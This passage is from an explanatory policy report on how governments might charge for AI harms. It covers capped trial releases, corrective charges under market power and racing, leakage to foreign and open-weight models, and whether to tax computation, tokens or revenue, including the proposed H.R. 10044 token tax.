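The regulator could correct this by charging more optimistic developers a higher rate per trial user, but only the developer knows how optimistic it is. If the regulator asked, every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic to lower its bill. A single rate for all developers would be too low for some and too high for others.

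Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows a full release at once. Otherwise it allows only a trial with a capped number of users, 250,000 in the example. After the trial, the regulator revises its estimate of the harm and either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. If the trial produces no useful results, the original estimate stands and the product stays off the market.

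The cap works even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes. Any developer more optimistic than the regulator wants a larger trial than the cap allows, so it runs one of exactly the size the regulator chose.

This result applies only to a flat charge per user during the trial. Once the trial is over, a simple tax works as well as an order in the model, because the regulator can charge nothing if the product is safe enough and set the tax equal to its full price if it isn't. During the trial, the waste under a flat charge depends on how much the developer and the regulator disagree about the value of the results. In the example, a developer that values the results 20 percent more than the regulator does wastes $100,000, while one that values them twice as much wastes the entire $2.5 million.

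A more complicated tax could do as well as the cap even during the trial. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that charges nothing if the trial is the right size and takes more than all the revenue if it isn't. That tax would in effect be a limit, and the regulator would still have to work out the right size.

### What a trial can reveal

The policy depends on trials revealing the harm. In the model, a large enough trial always produces information that both sides can see. This assumption may be reasonable for common problems such as bad financial advice. The UK's financial regulator has let companies test products on limited numbers of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach.

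Rare disasters are much harder to detect. Suppose one user in a million would cause a disaster with the product. A trial of 250,000 randomly chosen users would have only a 22 percent chance of including such a person. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 3 million users, and a trial that large would probably cause a disaster itself.

Real trial users are not chosen at random either. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues present this release as a real example of the kind of trial they describe. It shows that developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. But a developer that picks its trial users will naturally pick people it trusts, who are the least likely to misuse the model.

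For rare misuse, hiring experts to look for dangerous behaviour, which developers call red-teaming, makes more sense. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this but leave it out of their model for simplicity. Slow harms are a different problem, because a trial of a few months can't show how many jobs a product will eliminate over five years.

The second stage also works only if the developer can withdraw the product, which it can't do once it has published the weights. If release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. A regulator could still get some information by requiring a developer to offer an AI model on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights.

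Some developers may also be more pessimistic than the regulator, and might run trials too small for anyone to learn much from. A cap would not make these trials larger, so the regulator would also need to set a minimum size.

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs, so their policy is only as good as those beliefs. If the developer in the example was right that the chance of a disaster was 1 percent, keeping the product off the market would cost society $50 million. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a charge on realised harm works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risk, and the government can make developers pay for the damage. A trial is more attractive if developers and regulators disagree strongly, or if the damage would be hard to trace or too large for the developer to pay for.

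Most importantly for the choice of base, the model assumes that the developer can't make its product safer and can only decide how many people use it and at what price. It therefore leaves out the main advantage of a charge on harm. In practice, a developer whose product failed a trial could add safeguards and apply again, and would have a strong incentive to do so because it could otherwise lose the whole market. But once the regulator had approved the product, the developer would pay nothing for the harm that remained. A charge on that harm would give it a reason to keep improving its safeguards.

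## Allowing for competition among developers and countries

The developer in the safeguard example sold at cost and had no rivals, so it lost customers only when they gave up the product altogether. Real developers may charge well above cost. They also race to build more capable models, and their customers can switch to a foreign company or run a freely available model on their own machines. These conditions tend to weaken a charge on volume more than a charge on harm, except in cases of deliberate misuse.

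### A seller that already restricts its sales

A company without close competitors can make more money by selling less at a higher price, so its customers buy too little even without a charge. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that charging such a company for the full damage it does may make matters worse, because the charge reduces pollution but also further reduces output that the company already holds down. Fullerton and Metcalf (2002) explain in *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* that nobody can therefore tell in advance whether any tax is desirable.

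Rudik, in *Non-competitive output markets*, a set of lecture notes, derives the best charge for a monopolist. Suppose first that every unit does the same harm. Selling one more unit brings in the price, *P*, but the company has to lower its price slightly on all its other sales to find the extra buyer. Its extra revenue is therefore only *P − P ÷ ε*, where *ε* is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The company expands until this extra revenue equals the cost of one more unit, *c*, plus the charge, *s*:

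*P − P ÷ ε = c + s*

Society would like sales to expand until the price equals the cost plus the damage, *D*:

*P = c + D*

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives the rule:

*s = D − P ÷ ε*

If a unit costs $3 to produce, does $1 of damage and sells for $4, and the elasticity is 8, the charge should be $1 − $4 ÷ 8, or $0.50. The company adds a markup of another $0.50, so customers pay $4, which equals the production cost plus the damage. If the government charged the full $1, the company would still add a markup, and the price would rise to about $4.57.

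The discount grows quickly as demand becomes less responsive. With the same price and damage, the charge would fall to zero at an elasticity of 4 and become a subsidy of $1 a unit at an elasticity of 2.

In 1980 Barnett extended the rule to companies that can also reduce the harm per unit. Simpson, in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly* (1995), gives a version of it:

*charge per unit of harm = damage − markup × output lost per unit of harm prevented*

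The markup is the price minus the cost, including the charge, of supplying one more unit. If a company responds to a charge on harm mostly by installing safeguards, it gives up little output for each unit of harm it prevents, so the discount is small. A charge on volume prevents harm only by reducing output, so it needs the full discount.

Suppose the developer in the safeguard example adds a fixed markup of 50 cents a unit. Each lost sale now also costs society those 50 cents, because the customer would have paid that much more than the unit cost to make:

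| Charge | Net gain if the developer sells at cost | Net gain with a 50-cent markup |
|---|---|---|
| $1 per dollar of harm | $34.90 | $27.90 |
| $1 per unit | $10.00 | $0 |
| $0.50 per unit | $7.50 | $2.50 |

Market power reduces the gain from the charge on harm by a fifth and eliminates the gain from the $1 charge on volume. Halving the volume charge, in line with the rule, recovers only $2.50.

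The government could also lower the charge on harm, but it would gain little and risk a lot. At 60 cents per dollar of harm, the net gain would be $29.24. At 40 cents, the developer would no longer install the safeguard, and the gain would fall to $2.40. Rudik points out that a single charge can't correct both the harm and the shortage of output when a company chooses them separately. Correcting both would take a full charge on harm and a subsidy on output equal to the markup. In the example, the two together would gain $30.40, and leaving out the subsidy would reduce that by only $2.50.

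Some evidence comes from the American cement industry, which is highly concentrated and emits a lot of carbon. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2016), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, found that making cement companies pay for all the damage from their carbon could leave society worse off. Imports hardly compete in inland markets, so market power is the main complication there. If a ton of carbon does $45 of damage, the best tax in those markets is only $15 a ton, according to the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*. Emissions in their model largely follow production, so the tax works much like a charge on volume.

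In a 1984 paper cited in the same summary, Oates and Strassmann argued that the gains from a full corrective charge would probably be much larger than the losses from market power. The safeguard example suggests that both views could be right, because a full charge works badly in an industry that can reduce harm only by selling less, but works well in one with cheap safeguards.

### Does the rule apply to developers that lose money?

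Some AI developers have power over their prices, though they are not monopolists. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) measures concentration in the market for running AI models with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares and equals 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly like going from two equal companies to five. But *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the market is consolidating when measured in dollars instead of tokens, with concentration among model creators up by 72 percent.

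*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models still accounted for about three-quarters of the tokens in December 2025. Prices for closed models also stayed steady, while those for open-weight models fluctuated and tended to fall. But the market leader changed often, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025.

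Buchanan's argument concerns the markup over the cost of one more unit, so it applies even to companies that lose billions of dollars overall. By Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on computation for its customers for each dollar of sales it expected, and much of its loss came from developing new models. Its markup was therefore at most 40 cents per dollar of sales, and probably less, because serving customers also takes staff and other resources. Under the rule, a volume charge would be justified only if the harm were greater than the markup.

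The adjustment reverses if a developer sells below the cost of one more unit, as it does when it gives a model away to attract users. Customers then use the model too much, even if that use does no harm. If each unit did $1 of harm and the developer always priced it 50 cents below its cost, the best volume charge would be $1.50 per unit.

A government should therefore look at markups directly rather than infer them from elasticities. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity just above 1, based mainly on daily price differences between companies that run the same model. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, calls overall demand inelastic. With a price of $4 and an elasticity of 1.1, the monopoly rule gives a subsidy of $2.64 a unit. But the rule assumes that a company sets its price to maximize current profit, and a developer building its customer base may charge much less.

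When a few unequal companies compete, the best charge may be above or below the damage. In Simpson's model of two companies, a charge can shift sales from the less efficient company to the more efficient one, and this benefit can justify a charge above the damage. A company may support a charge that raises its rival's costs more than its own. At most one of the two can profit this way, and the rate it prefers is normally too high for customers and companies combined, leaving aside the harm.

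Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is among those who have proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government. A flat tax per token favours expensive models over cheap ones, so a seller of expensive models could lose less business. This doesn't show why Amodei proposed the tax, but legislators should find out who would gain before treating a company's support as evidence for a particular rate. Simpson concludes that charging for the full damage may be the best rule in practice because governments can so rarely tell which case applies. That is reasonable for a charge on harm, but with a charge on volume it could cancel the whole benefit, as in the example with the 50-cent markup.

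### Racing and the price of computation

Market power leads companies to sell too little, while racing leads them to develop new models too quickly or with too little care. A charge on training computation raises its price, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether more expensive computation would make a race safer.

In their model, each developer buys computation and divides it between performance and safety. If *x* is the computation it spends on performance and *y* the computation it spends on safety, then:

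*performance = B × x^β*

*safety = A × y^α ÷ performance^θ*

- **β** is the percentage by which performance rises when a developer spends 1 percent more computation on it.
- **α** is the same for safety.
- **θ** is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent, because more capable systems are harder to make safe.
- **A** and **B** measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work.

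Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding it. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and every developer suffers a loss. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

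If the developers are identical, more expensive computation makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α ÷ β*. A higher price leads developers to buy less computation for both performance and safety. Less performance work produces weaker systems that are easier to make safe, but less safety work leaves any given system more dangerous. The three exponents determine which effect is larger.

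Suppose that *α* and *β* are both 0.5, each developer starts with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, and a charge leads it to halve both kinds of spending. This multiplies safety by 0.5^(*α − θβ*). If *θ* is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise from 9 to about 10.7, and the chance rises to 91.5 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds fall to about 7.6, and the chance falls to 88.3 percent.

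Developers in the model can also change how they divide their computation, so Jensen and colleagues computed the outcome for many combinations of values. They describe their claims as robust observations about the model, not mathematical proofs. In the model, there is only one round of competition, computation is the only input, and developers can't enter or leave.

Nobody has measured *θ* for today's most capable models. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they also cite a 2022 experiment in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved similarly as the models grew. The trade-off can disappear if customers insist on safety, as they might with self-driving cars. It is probably stronger for risks to people who are not customers.

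The effect of a charge on training computation therefore depends on numbers that no regulator knows. Jensen and colleagues don't model a charge on harm, but it would act like an increase in the loss that a developer suffers in a disaster. It would make safety work worth more to each developer whatever the value of *θ*, provided that the developer had to pay according to its estimated risk before any disaster.

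A token tax would make the prize smaller, which in the model is the same as making both computation and disasters more costly relative to the prize. The higher relative cost of disasters favours safety, so a token tax may be somewhat better than a charge on computation. But the tax would still be no lower for a developer that made its model safer.

### When the racers are unequal

Jensen and colleagues also study what happens when one developer pays half as much for computation as its rival. Exempting a developer from a charge on computation would give it the same kind of advantage.

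Suppose one developer gets twice as much performance as another from the same computation. If the trade-off between safety and performance is fairly strong, giving the stronger developer a discount on the charge makes the race safer, because a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety. A discount for the weaker developer narrows the gap and encourages both to spend less on safety. If the trade-off is weak and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to give the discount to the weaker one, since a wider gap would lead it to take more risks. If the trade-off is very strong, it is safest to give neither a discount.

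This complicates the common idea of exempting small developers. To protect smaller businesses, Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to AI companies with revenue above a threshold. A similar threshold for a charge on computation would help the companies that are behind, and that makes the race more dangerous if the trade-off is fairly strong.

Favouring the more careful developer doesn't reliably help either. It helps if the rival believes that safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the two differ only moderately, the rival may cut corners to keep up and add more risk than the careful developer can offset. If they differ only in that the careful developer is more afraid of a disaster, giving the discount to the rival is often safer, because the rival is then under less pressure to cut corners. A charge on harm avoids this choice between companies,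 because either one can lower its charge by making its model safer.

In the model, a large enough advantage for one developer always makes the race safe, because the others can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the winner gains nothing from greater performance once its rivals have dropped out. Such an advantage would also create a monopoly, with the problems that Buchanan described.

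### What later race models have found

Later models support charging for dangerous conduct, but they show that the charge may have to be large. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe steps. A safe step moves a company forward by 1, while an unsafe step moves it forward by 1.5 but raises its chance of losing everything at the end. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front wins the prize.

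*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what each company can expect if it takes only safe steps or only unsafe ones. If unsafe play carries a 30 percent risk of losing everything, the expected scores are:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Play unsafe** | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Both companies would do better if both played safe than if both played unsafe, but each does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does. Playing safe against a safe rival becomes worthwhile only if the risk is at least 51.5 percent. Between that level and 92.1 percent, the companies can settle into both playing safe or both playing unsafe, depending on what each expects of the other.

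A charge on unsafe play could have the same effect as a higher risk. At the 30 percent risk, a charge of 27 points for playing unsafe throughout would be enough to keep two safe companies safe, but persuading a company to play safe against an unsafe rival would take more than 42 points. A charge might therefore be high enough to prevent a dangerous race but too low to stop one that has already begun. A charge on every round, whether safe or unsafe, would not affect which way a company chooses to play. In the experiment, players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe steps, so the developers that most need a strong incentive may be the ones that are losing.

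Even a perfect charge on harm would not remove the prize for coming first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger that a company creates for others from its desire to win. If winning mainly takes business from a rival, some of the spending on speed is wasteful even when nobody gets hurt. This waste is the best argument for a charge on training computation in a race, but a charge on harm would still be needed alongside it.

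The same paper summarises two other models from 2026. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources toward speed. Fudenberg and Koh found that two companies can keep racing indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. They also found that companies have more difficulty holding back when they can't see each other's capabilities. A charge on harm that made companies reveal what their models can do might therefore help slow a race even before anyone paid it.

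Competition can increase investment in safety. It generally does in Tsoy's model of companies that build products on a language model, because accidents in that model cost the companies themselves money. Competition rewards safety that customers and companies pay for, but not the protection of outsiders, whom a corrective charge is meant to help.

### Charges that stop at the border

A charge in one country gives companies and customers a reason to go elsewhere. *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, a commentary from the US think tank Reason Foundation, argues that a tax on computation would harm American innovation and competitiveness. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation raised a similar objection to any special tax on AI in comments to Bloomberg Government. He would rather extend existing value-added taxes to more digital services.

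Whether relocating a data centre or training run defeats the charge depends on the harm. If a data centre moves from a dry region to a wet one, it stops straining the dry region's water supply, and the charge has worked. But moving carbon emissions abroad doesn't reduce the damage, and a dangerous model trained abroad can still harm people at home. For such harms, a charge on training computation is especially easy to escape, because a developer can train a model in one country and sell access to it in all the others.

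Irwin and colleagues reply that a government can levy a token tax at the point of sale, in the country where the customer uses the model. If a customer in Greece used an American company's model on a server in Iceland, the company would owe tax to Greece. Moving the server or the company's headquarters would not change the bill. Countries without AI companies of their own could also collect some of the tax. Reason Foundation itself considers a tax on final consumption more moderate than one on computation, but thinks it is too early for either.

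The reply answers the objection about where companies locate but does not solve the problem of enforcement. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check the token counts that AI companies report. Many of the countries that would benefit most from the tax have few large data centres, so they would have to rely on cloud companies abroad for these checks.

Other countries could also retaliate. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies, the United States threatened tariffs on countries that refused to withdraw them. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, and point to the EU's success in passing its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. Any charge on large foreign developers risks retaliation, whatever its base. A high revenue threshold might increase the risk, because hardly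 anyone except American and Chinese companies would pay.

### What leaks under each base

Under a charge on harm, the developer in the safeguard example lost 14 customers' worth of sales, and under a charge on volume it lost 20. Suppose some of those customers switch to a foreign model that the charge doesn't reach and that does $1 of harm a unit:

| Share of lost sales that go abroad | Fall in total harm, charge on harm | Fall in total harm, charge on volume |
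|---|---|---|
| None | $65.60 | $20.00 |
| Half | $58.60 | $10.00 |
| All | $51.60 | $0 |

If all the lost sales go abroad, the charge on volume achieves nothing, because it reduces harm only by reducing sales. The charge on harm still achieves most of its benefit, since the customers who stay use a safer product.

Cement again shows how much leakage can matter when a charge works mainly by reducing output. In coastal markets, where American companies compete with imports, Microeconomic Insights puts the best carbon tax at only $5 a ton, even though each ton does $45 of damage. With a matching tax on the carbon in imports, the best rate rises to $25. Refunds based on output can also reduce the loss of business.

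A token tax at the point of sale already includes such a matching tax, because foreign companies pay it on their sales too. This is an advantage of charging for volume. A government could also levy a harm charge on every model sold in the country, but it would have to assess foreign models and apply a default rate to any developer that refused. The harm charge would be better than a token tax if those assessments were reliable; otherwise, the token tax would be easier to apply.

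### Open-weight models

Open-weight models give customers another option, since anyone can download one and run it without buying tokens from its developer. Lower prices alone have not yet persuaded most customers to switch. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled an average of 80 percent of monthly tokens on OpenRouter, although they cost six times as much as open ones. MIT Sloan reports their estimate that better use of open models could save customers about $25 billion a year, in a market worth more than $35 billion. Nagle acknowledges that switching has costs, which the estimate leaves out.

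A modest tax would change this comparison only slightly. If a closed model costs $6 per million tokens and an open one $1, a 10 percent tax that missed the open model entirely would widen the gap from $5 to $5.60. Customers who already accept a $5 gap probably won't leave over another 60 cents. But *State of AI* finds that hobbyists and developers' automated systems are very sensitive to cost, while businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices. Most leakage would therefore come from the cheaper uses. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and its users can switch models more easily than most, so other customers may respond even less.

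Deliberate misuse is different, because attackers have a strong reason to switch models when a closed model refuses their requests. If the safeguard in the example is a filter and every attacker it blocks moves to an equally capable open model, the filter prevents no harm. It still prevents harm while the open models are less capable.

That period is short, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. Suppose a new capability would let attackers do $10 million of damage a month, and filters on the closed models stop all of it. The filters will have prevented $40 million of damage if open models catch up after four months, or $70 million if they take seven. A charge based on all the damage attackers could do with the capability would therefore overstate what the developer can prevent. The filters are still useful, because defenders can use the delay to repair their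 software, and each new closed model opens another gap.

A token tax does even less about such attackers, who can avoid it by downloading a model. Neither a charge on harm nor a charge on volume reaches foreign developers who publish their weights for free, because they sell nothing in the country. A US charge on releasing weights could discourage American developers from publishing theirs, but attackers could still download models published in other countries.

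### A firm's own machines

A government can still charge the cloud companies within its borders that run open-weight models for customers. It is harder to charge a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, because there is no sale and no outside company to count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their proposal. They suggest research into an international registry of advanced chips and into hardware that can report how it is used.

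The largest users have the most to gain from avoiding the tax this way. Under a 10 percent tax, a company that spends $50 million a year on tokens would owe $5 million, which could pay for a lot of equipment and staff, while one that spends $5,000 would owe $500 and have little reason to avoid it. A tax meant to charge for displaced work could therefore fail to collect from the employers that automate the most. This would matter less under the design of Irwin and colleagues, which already exempts purchases by businesses.

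A charge on harm would not automatically solve the problem, because a regulator can't easily assess a system it doesn't know about. For job losses, however, the regulator could check the employer's payroll instead of its computers. A tax on layoffs would cost an employer the same whether it had replaced its workers with a closed model, a foreign one or a copy running on its own computers.

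## Choosing the unit: computation, tokens, revenue, electricity or users

A tax on layoffs can rely on payroll records, which every employer already keeps. A charge on volume could rely on a developer's training logs, invoices, accounts, electricity meters or user counts, depending on the unit. Each unit also gives companies different ways to lower their bills, some of which benefit no one else.

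### Computation

Developers usually estimate the computation used in pre-training with a simple formula:

*computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens*

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only those count toward the total.

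Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

A regulator can check the computation a developer declares against the number of chips it used, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 percent of that speed, would take about 35 days to perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations. A developer that declared half that amount would have to explain what the chips did for the other 17 days. The check is approximate because it depends on the share of their top speed that the chips reached. If the developer claimed 30 percent instead of 40, the estimate would fall by a quarter.

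Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already record how much computation their customers use and whether it goes to pre-training or to running models. They also accept that a tax on FLOP may be easier to audit than one on tokens. But when a developer owns its data centres, no outside company keeps these records.

A threshold gives developers a reason to split their runs. The developer in the example could describe its run as three separate ones, of 8, 8 and 4 trillion tokens, each below 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act deals with this by counting a model's cumulative training computation, but a tax authority that did the same would have to decide where a model's history begins. If a company downloads published weights and trains them further, taxing it on all the computation since the beginning might tax the same work twice, but taxing it only on the computation it added would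 let a developer stay below the threshold by passing a half-trained model to a sister company.

With a flat rate and no threshold, companies would save nothing by splitting one large run into three small ones. But the charge would reach far beyond AI. In Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht asks whether it would cover a chip that renders a video game or a laptop running code. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that companies relabel their computation or so broad that it taxes everything with a processor. A threshold would exclude the laptops but restore the incentive to split runs.

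The formula also works poorly for reinforcement learning. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, whether or not the developer trains on the answer. If the model writes ten attempts and the developer trains it on one of them, the total is 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter for each token in the chosen attempt. A tax official who applied the formula only to the chosen attempt would count 6 of these and miss more than three-quarters of the work.

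A charge on training computation discourages large runs, and experiments too if the law counts them. It also rewards more efficient training, even though efficiency doesn't make a model less dangerous. The chips, the cloud company and the developer may all be in different places, according to National Law Review, so it is hard to say which country should collect the money.

### Tokens

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues for a token tax in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (The American Prospect, 2026), noting that providers already count tokens for billing. But the law would still have to define which tokens are taxable.

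A model typically processes the whole conversation so far each time it replies. In a conversation of ten 500-token exchanges, the user sees 5,000 tokens, but the model processes 500 in the first exchange, 1,000 in the second and so on, for a total of 27,500. Providers often store the earlier part and charge less for reusing it. Depending on the definition of a taxable token, the total could be 5,000, 27,500 or something in between.

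A developer could also lower its token count by redesigning its model to divide text into longer pieces. Making the pieces twice as long would halve the count for the same amount of text. Even without a redesign, a provider could declare fewer tokens than its model used, because the same text can often be divided in more than one valid way.

Invoices limit this kind of cheating, because a provider that bills by the token wants a high count on its customers' bills. Irwin and colleagues worry that a provider might overcharge its customers while declaring less to the government, but a tax authority could compare the bills with the declarations. Reasoning tokens, which a model produces before it answers, are harder to check because providers often hide them, which prevents outsiders from counting them.

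Irwin and colleagues propose to check token counts in stages. A cloud company would first try to verify them from outside the model. If that failed, the provider would pay for a standard number of tokens per request, based on the average for that type of model. Irwin and colleagues compare this to the standard rates Norway uses against tax evasion. Auditors would get access to the inside of the system only as a last resort. Reliable methods for the first two stages do not exist yet, so for now auditors would need inside access. Companies are likely to resist this to protect their trade secrets.

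A standard count would also change what the tax discourages. Suppose the standard is 1,000 tokens per request and a provider reduces its average answer to 600. Its tax falls by 40 percent if it can prove the lower figure. Otherwise, it still pays for 1,000 and can lower its bill only by answering fewer requests.

Token counts vary for reasons unrelated to harm or value. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so a flat rate would charge some speakers more for the same help. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates to correct for this. According to the National Law Review, a less efficient model can also use far more tokens for the same task, so a business's tax would depend heavily on which model it chose.

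### A fixed sum per token

In May 2026 the investor Mark Cuban proposed a US federal tax on commercial AI providers of less than 50 cents per million tokens. According to Digital Today, he expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first. Raising that much would require 20,000 trillion taxable tokens a year at 50 cents per million, or 40,000 trillion at 25 cents.

A flat charge per token raises the price of cheap models by the largest percentage. A levy of 50 cents per million tokens would add 5 percent to a price of $10 per million and 100 percent to a price of 50 cents. A tax of 3 percent of revenue would add 30 cents to the higher price and 1.5 cents to the lower one, so it would not change which model was the better buy.

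Falling prices make a fixed levy per token harder to maintain. The AI Daily Brief puts the fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. This presumably refers to the price of a given level of capability, since the closed models on OpenRouter held their prices fairly steady. If a capability that costs $10 per million tokens today cost 5 cents a year from now, a levy of 50 cents per million tokens would rise from 5 percent of the price to ten times the price. To keep the levy at 5 percent, the government would have to cut it to a quarter of a cent, and revenue would then fall unless people used 200 times as many tokens.

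Cuban mainly argued that the tax would relieve the power grid by pushing companies to reuse stored results, send easy requests to smaller models and choose better locations for their computation. Reusing stored results would lower the tax only if the law did not count the reused tokens. Sending a request to a smaller model or a different region saves electricity or eases local strain, but the provider would owe the same tax for the same number of tokens. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, replied that companies already have enough reason to be efficient, and warned that the government would have to track everyone's use of AI to collect the tax.

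Cuban would exempt open-source models and anything people run on their own devices. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator in Michigan, would limit her token tax to commercial uses and spend the money on apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Both exemptions spare hobbyists, but to apply McMorrow's, a provider would have to know what its customers use the model for, which it can't tell from billing records.

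### Revenue

Dario Amodei has suggested a tax of 3 percent on revenue from the use of models, which the government would redistribute. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he called this a reasonable solution even though it was against his economic interest. Anthropic projected $4.5 billion of revenue for 2025, so the tax would have been $135 million if all of that revenue came from selling the use of models. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay 10 percent on its use of tokens.

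Revenue has the best records of any unit. Companies already report it to investors and on tax returns, and auditors check it. Companies also have revenue before they turn a profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on windfall profits would not discourage worthwhile investments, but Gordon and Patel warn that it may not raise much money for years.

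It is difficult to decide which revenue comes from AI. Suppose a software company sells an AI assistant for $20 a month and an office package for $30. Under a 3 percent tax on AI revenue, it would owe 60 cents a month for each assistant subscription. If it instead sold the two together for $50 and attributed $5 of the price to the assistant, it would owe 15 cents. A company could also sell AI to a subsidiary at an artificially low price, or give the AI away and earn its money from advertising.

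A company that builds a model for its own use, or publishes the weights for free, has no AI revenue. Revenue is a poor base for charging for most of the harms considered so far, because a company can do a great deal of damage with a model it doesn't sell. It is a better base than tokens for raising money from companies that do sell AI.

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax revenue one step earlier, by charging data-centre operators a share of their gross receipts. Most of these operators sell computing to other companies, so the tax would fall on anyone who rented it, whether or not they used it for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders would instead levy a one-time tax of 50 percent on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, giving the public shares in the companies. The amount would not depend on what the companies did afterwards, so the tax would give them little reason to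 change how much AI they sold or how safe it was.

### The "greater of" rule in H.R. 10044

In May 2026, Casar planned to measure both tokens and the computing power behind them, so that companies could not avoid the tax by manipulating one count. The bill he introduced in August, H.R. 10044, pairs tokens with revenue instead. It went to two House committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026).

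The bill would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an analysis of the bill's provisions, describes two calculations:

*token amount = 2% × fair market value of tokens processed*

*transaction amount = 3% × (payments for AI services + certain dealings with related companies)*

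A company would owe whichever amount is larger. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt, and the tax would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law.

Because the transaction rate is higher, the token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times what the company received. Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of AI services and owes $30 million on those sales. If it also gives away use worth $400 million, its tokens are worth $1.4 billion and the token amount is $28 million, so it owes $30 million. If it instead gives away use worth $1 billion, the token amount is $40 million, so it owes $40 million.

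Casar gave a different reason for the rule in an interview in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, saying he wanted to stop companies from escaping the tax by quickly changing the definition of a token. But a tax on the value of tokens is already fairly safe from this, because a developer that made its tokens twice as long would have half as many, each worth about twice as much. The rule is more useful against free products and against bundles in which a company attributes hardly any of the price to AI.

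How much the rule adds depends on whether it counts tokens sold or tokens processed. The summary in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) refers to the value of tokens that companies sell, whereas PRIA refers to tokens processed. If only sold tokens counted, their value would normally be close to the revenue from selling them, and the token amount would almost never be the larger one. If all processed tokens counted, the tax could reach a developer's own use of its models. The government would then need a fair market value for tokens that nobody buys, including those from models the developer has never released.

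The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they rise if unemployment goes higher. The bill uses a measure called U-4, which also counts people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. A recession unrelated to AI would therefore also raise the tax. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession might not qualify.

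The measure can also miss damage. A translator who loses her job to AI and finds a worse-paid one in a shop doesn't raise U-4. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study such effects, including lower pay and shorter hours, but the findings would not affect the rate.

Under the bill, a company that runs an open-weight model would pay the tax itself if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. This brings the tax closer to a charge on harm. If the two accounting firms from earlier both ran an open-weight model, only the one that dismissed a third of its accountants would owe the tax.

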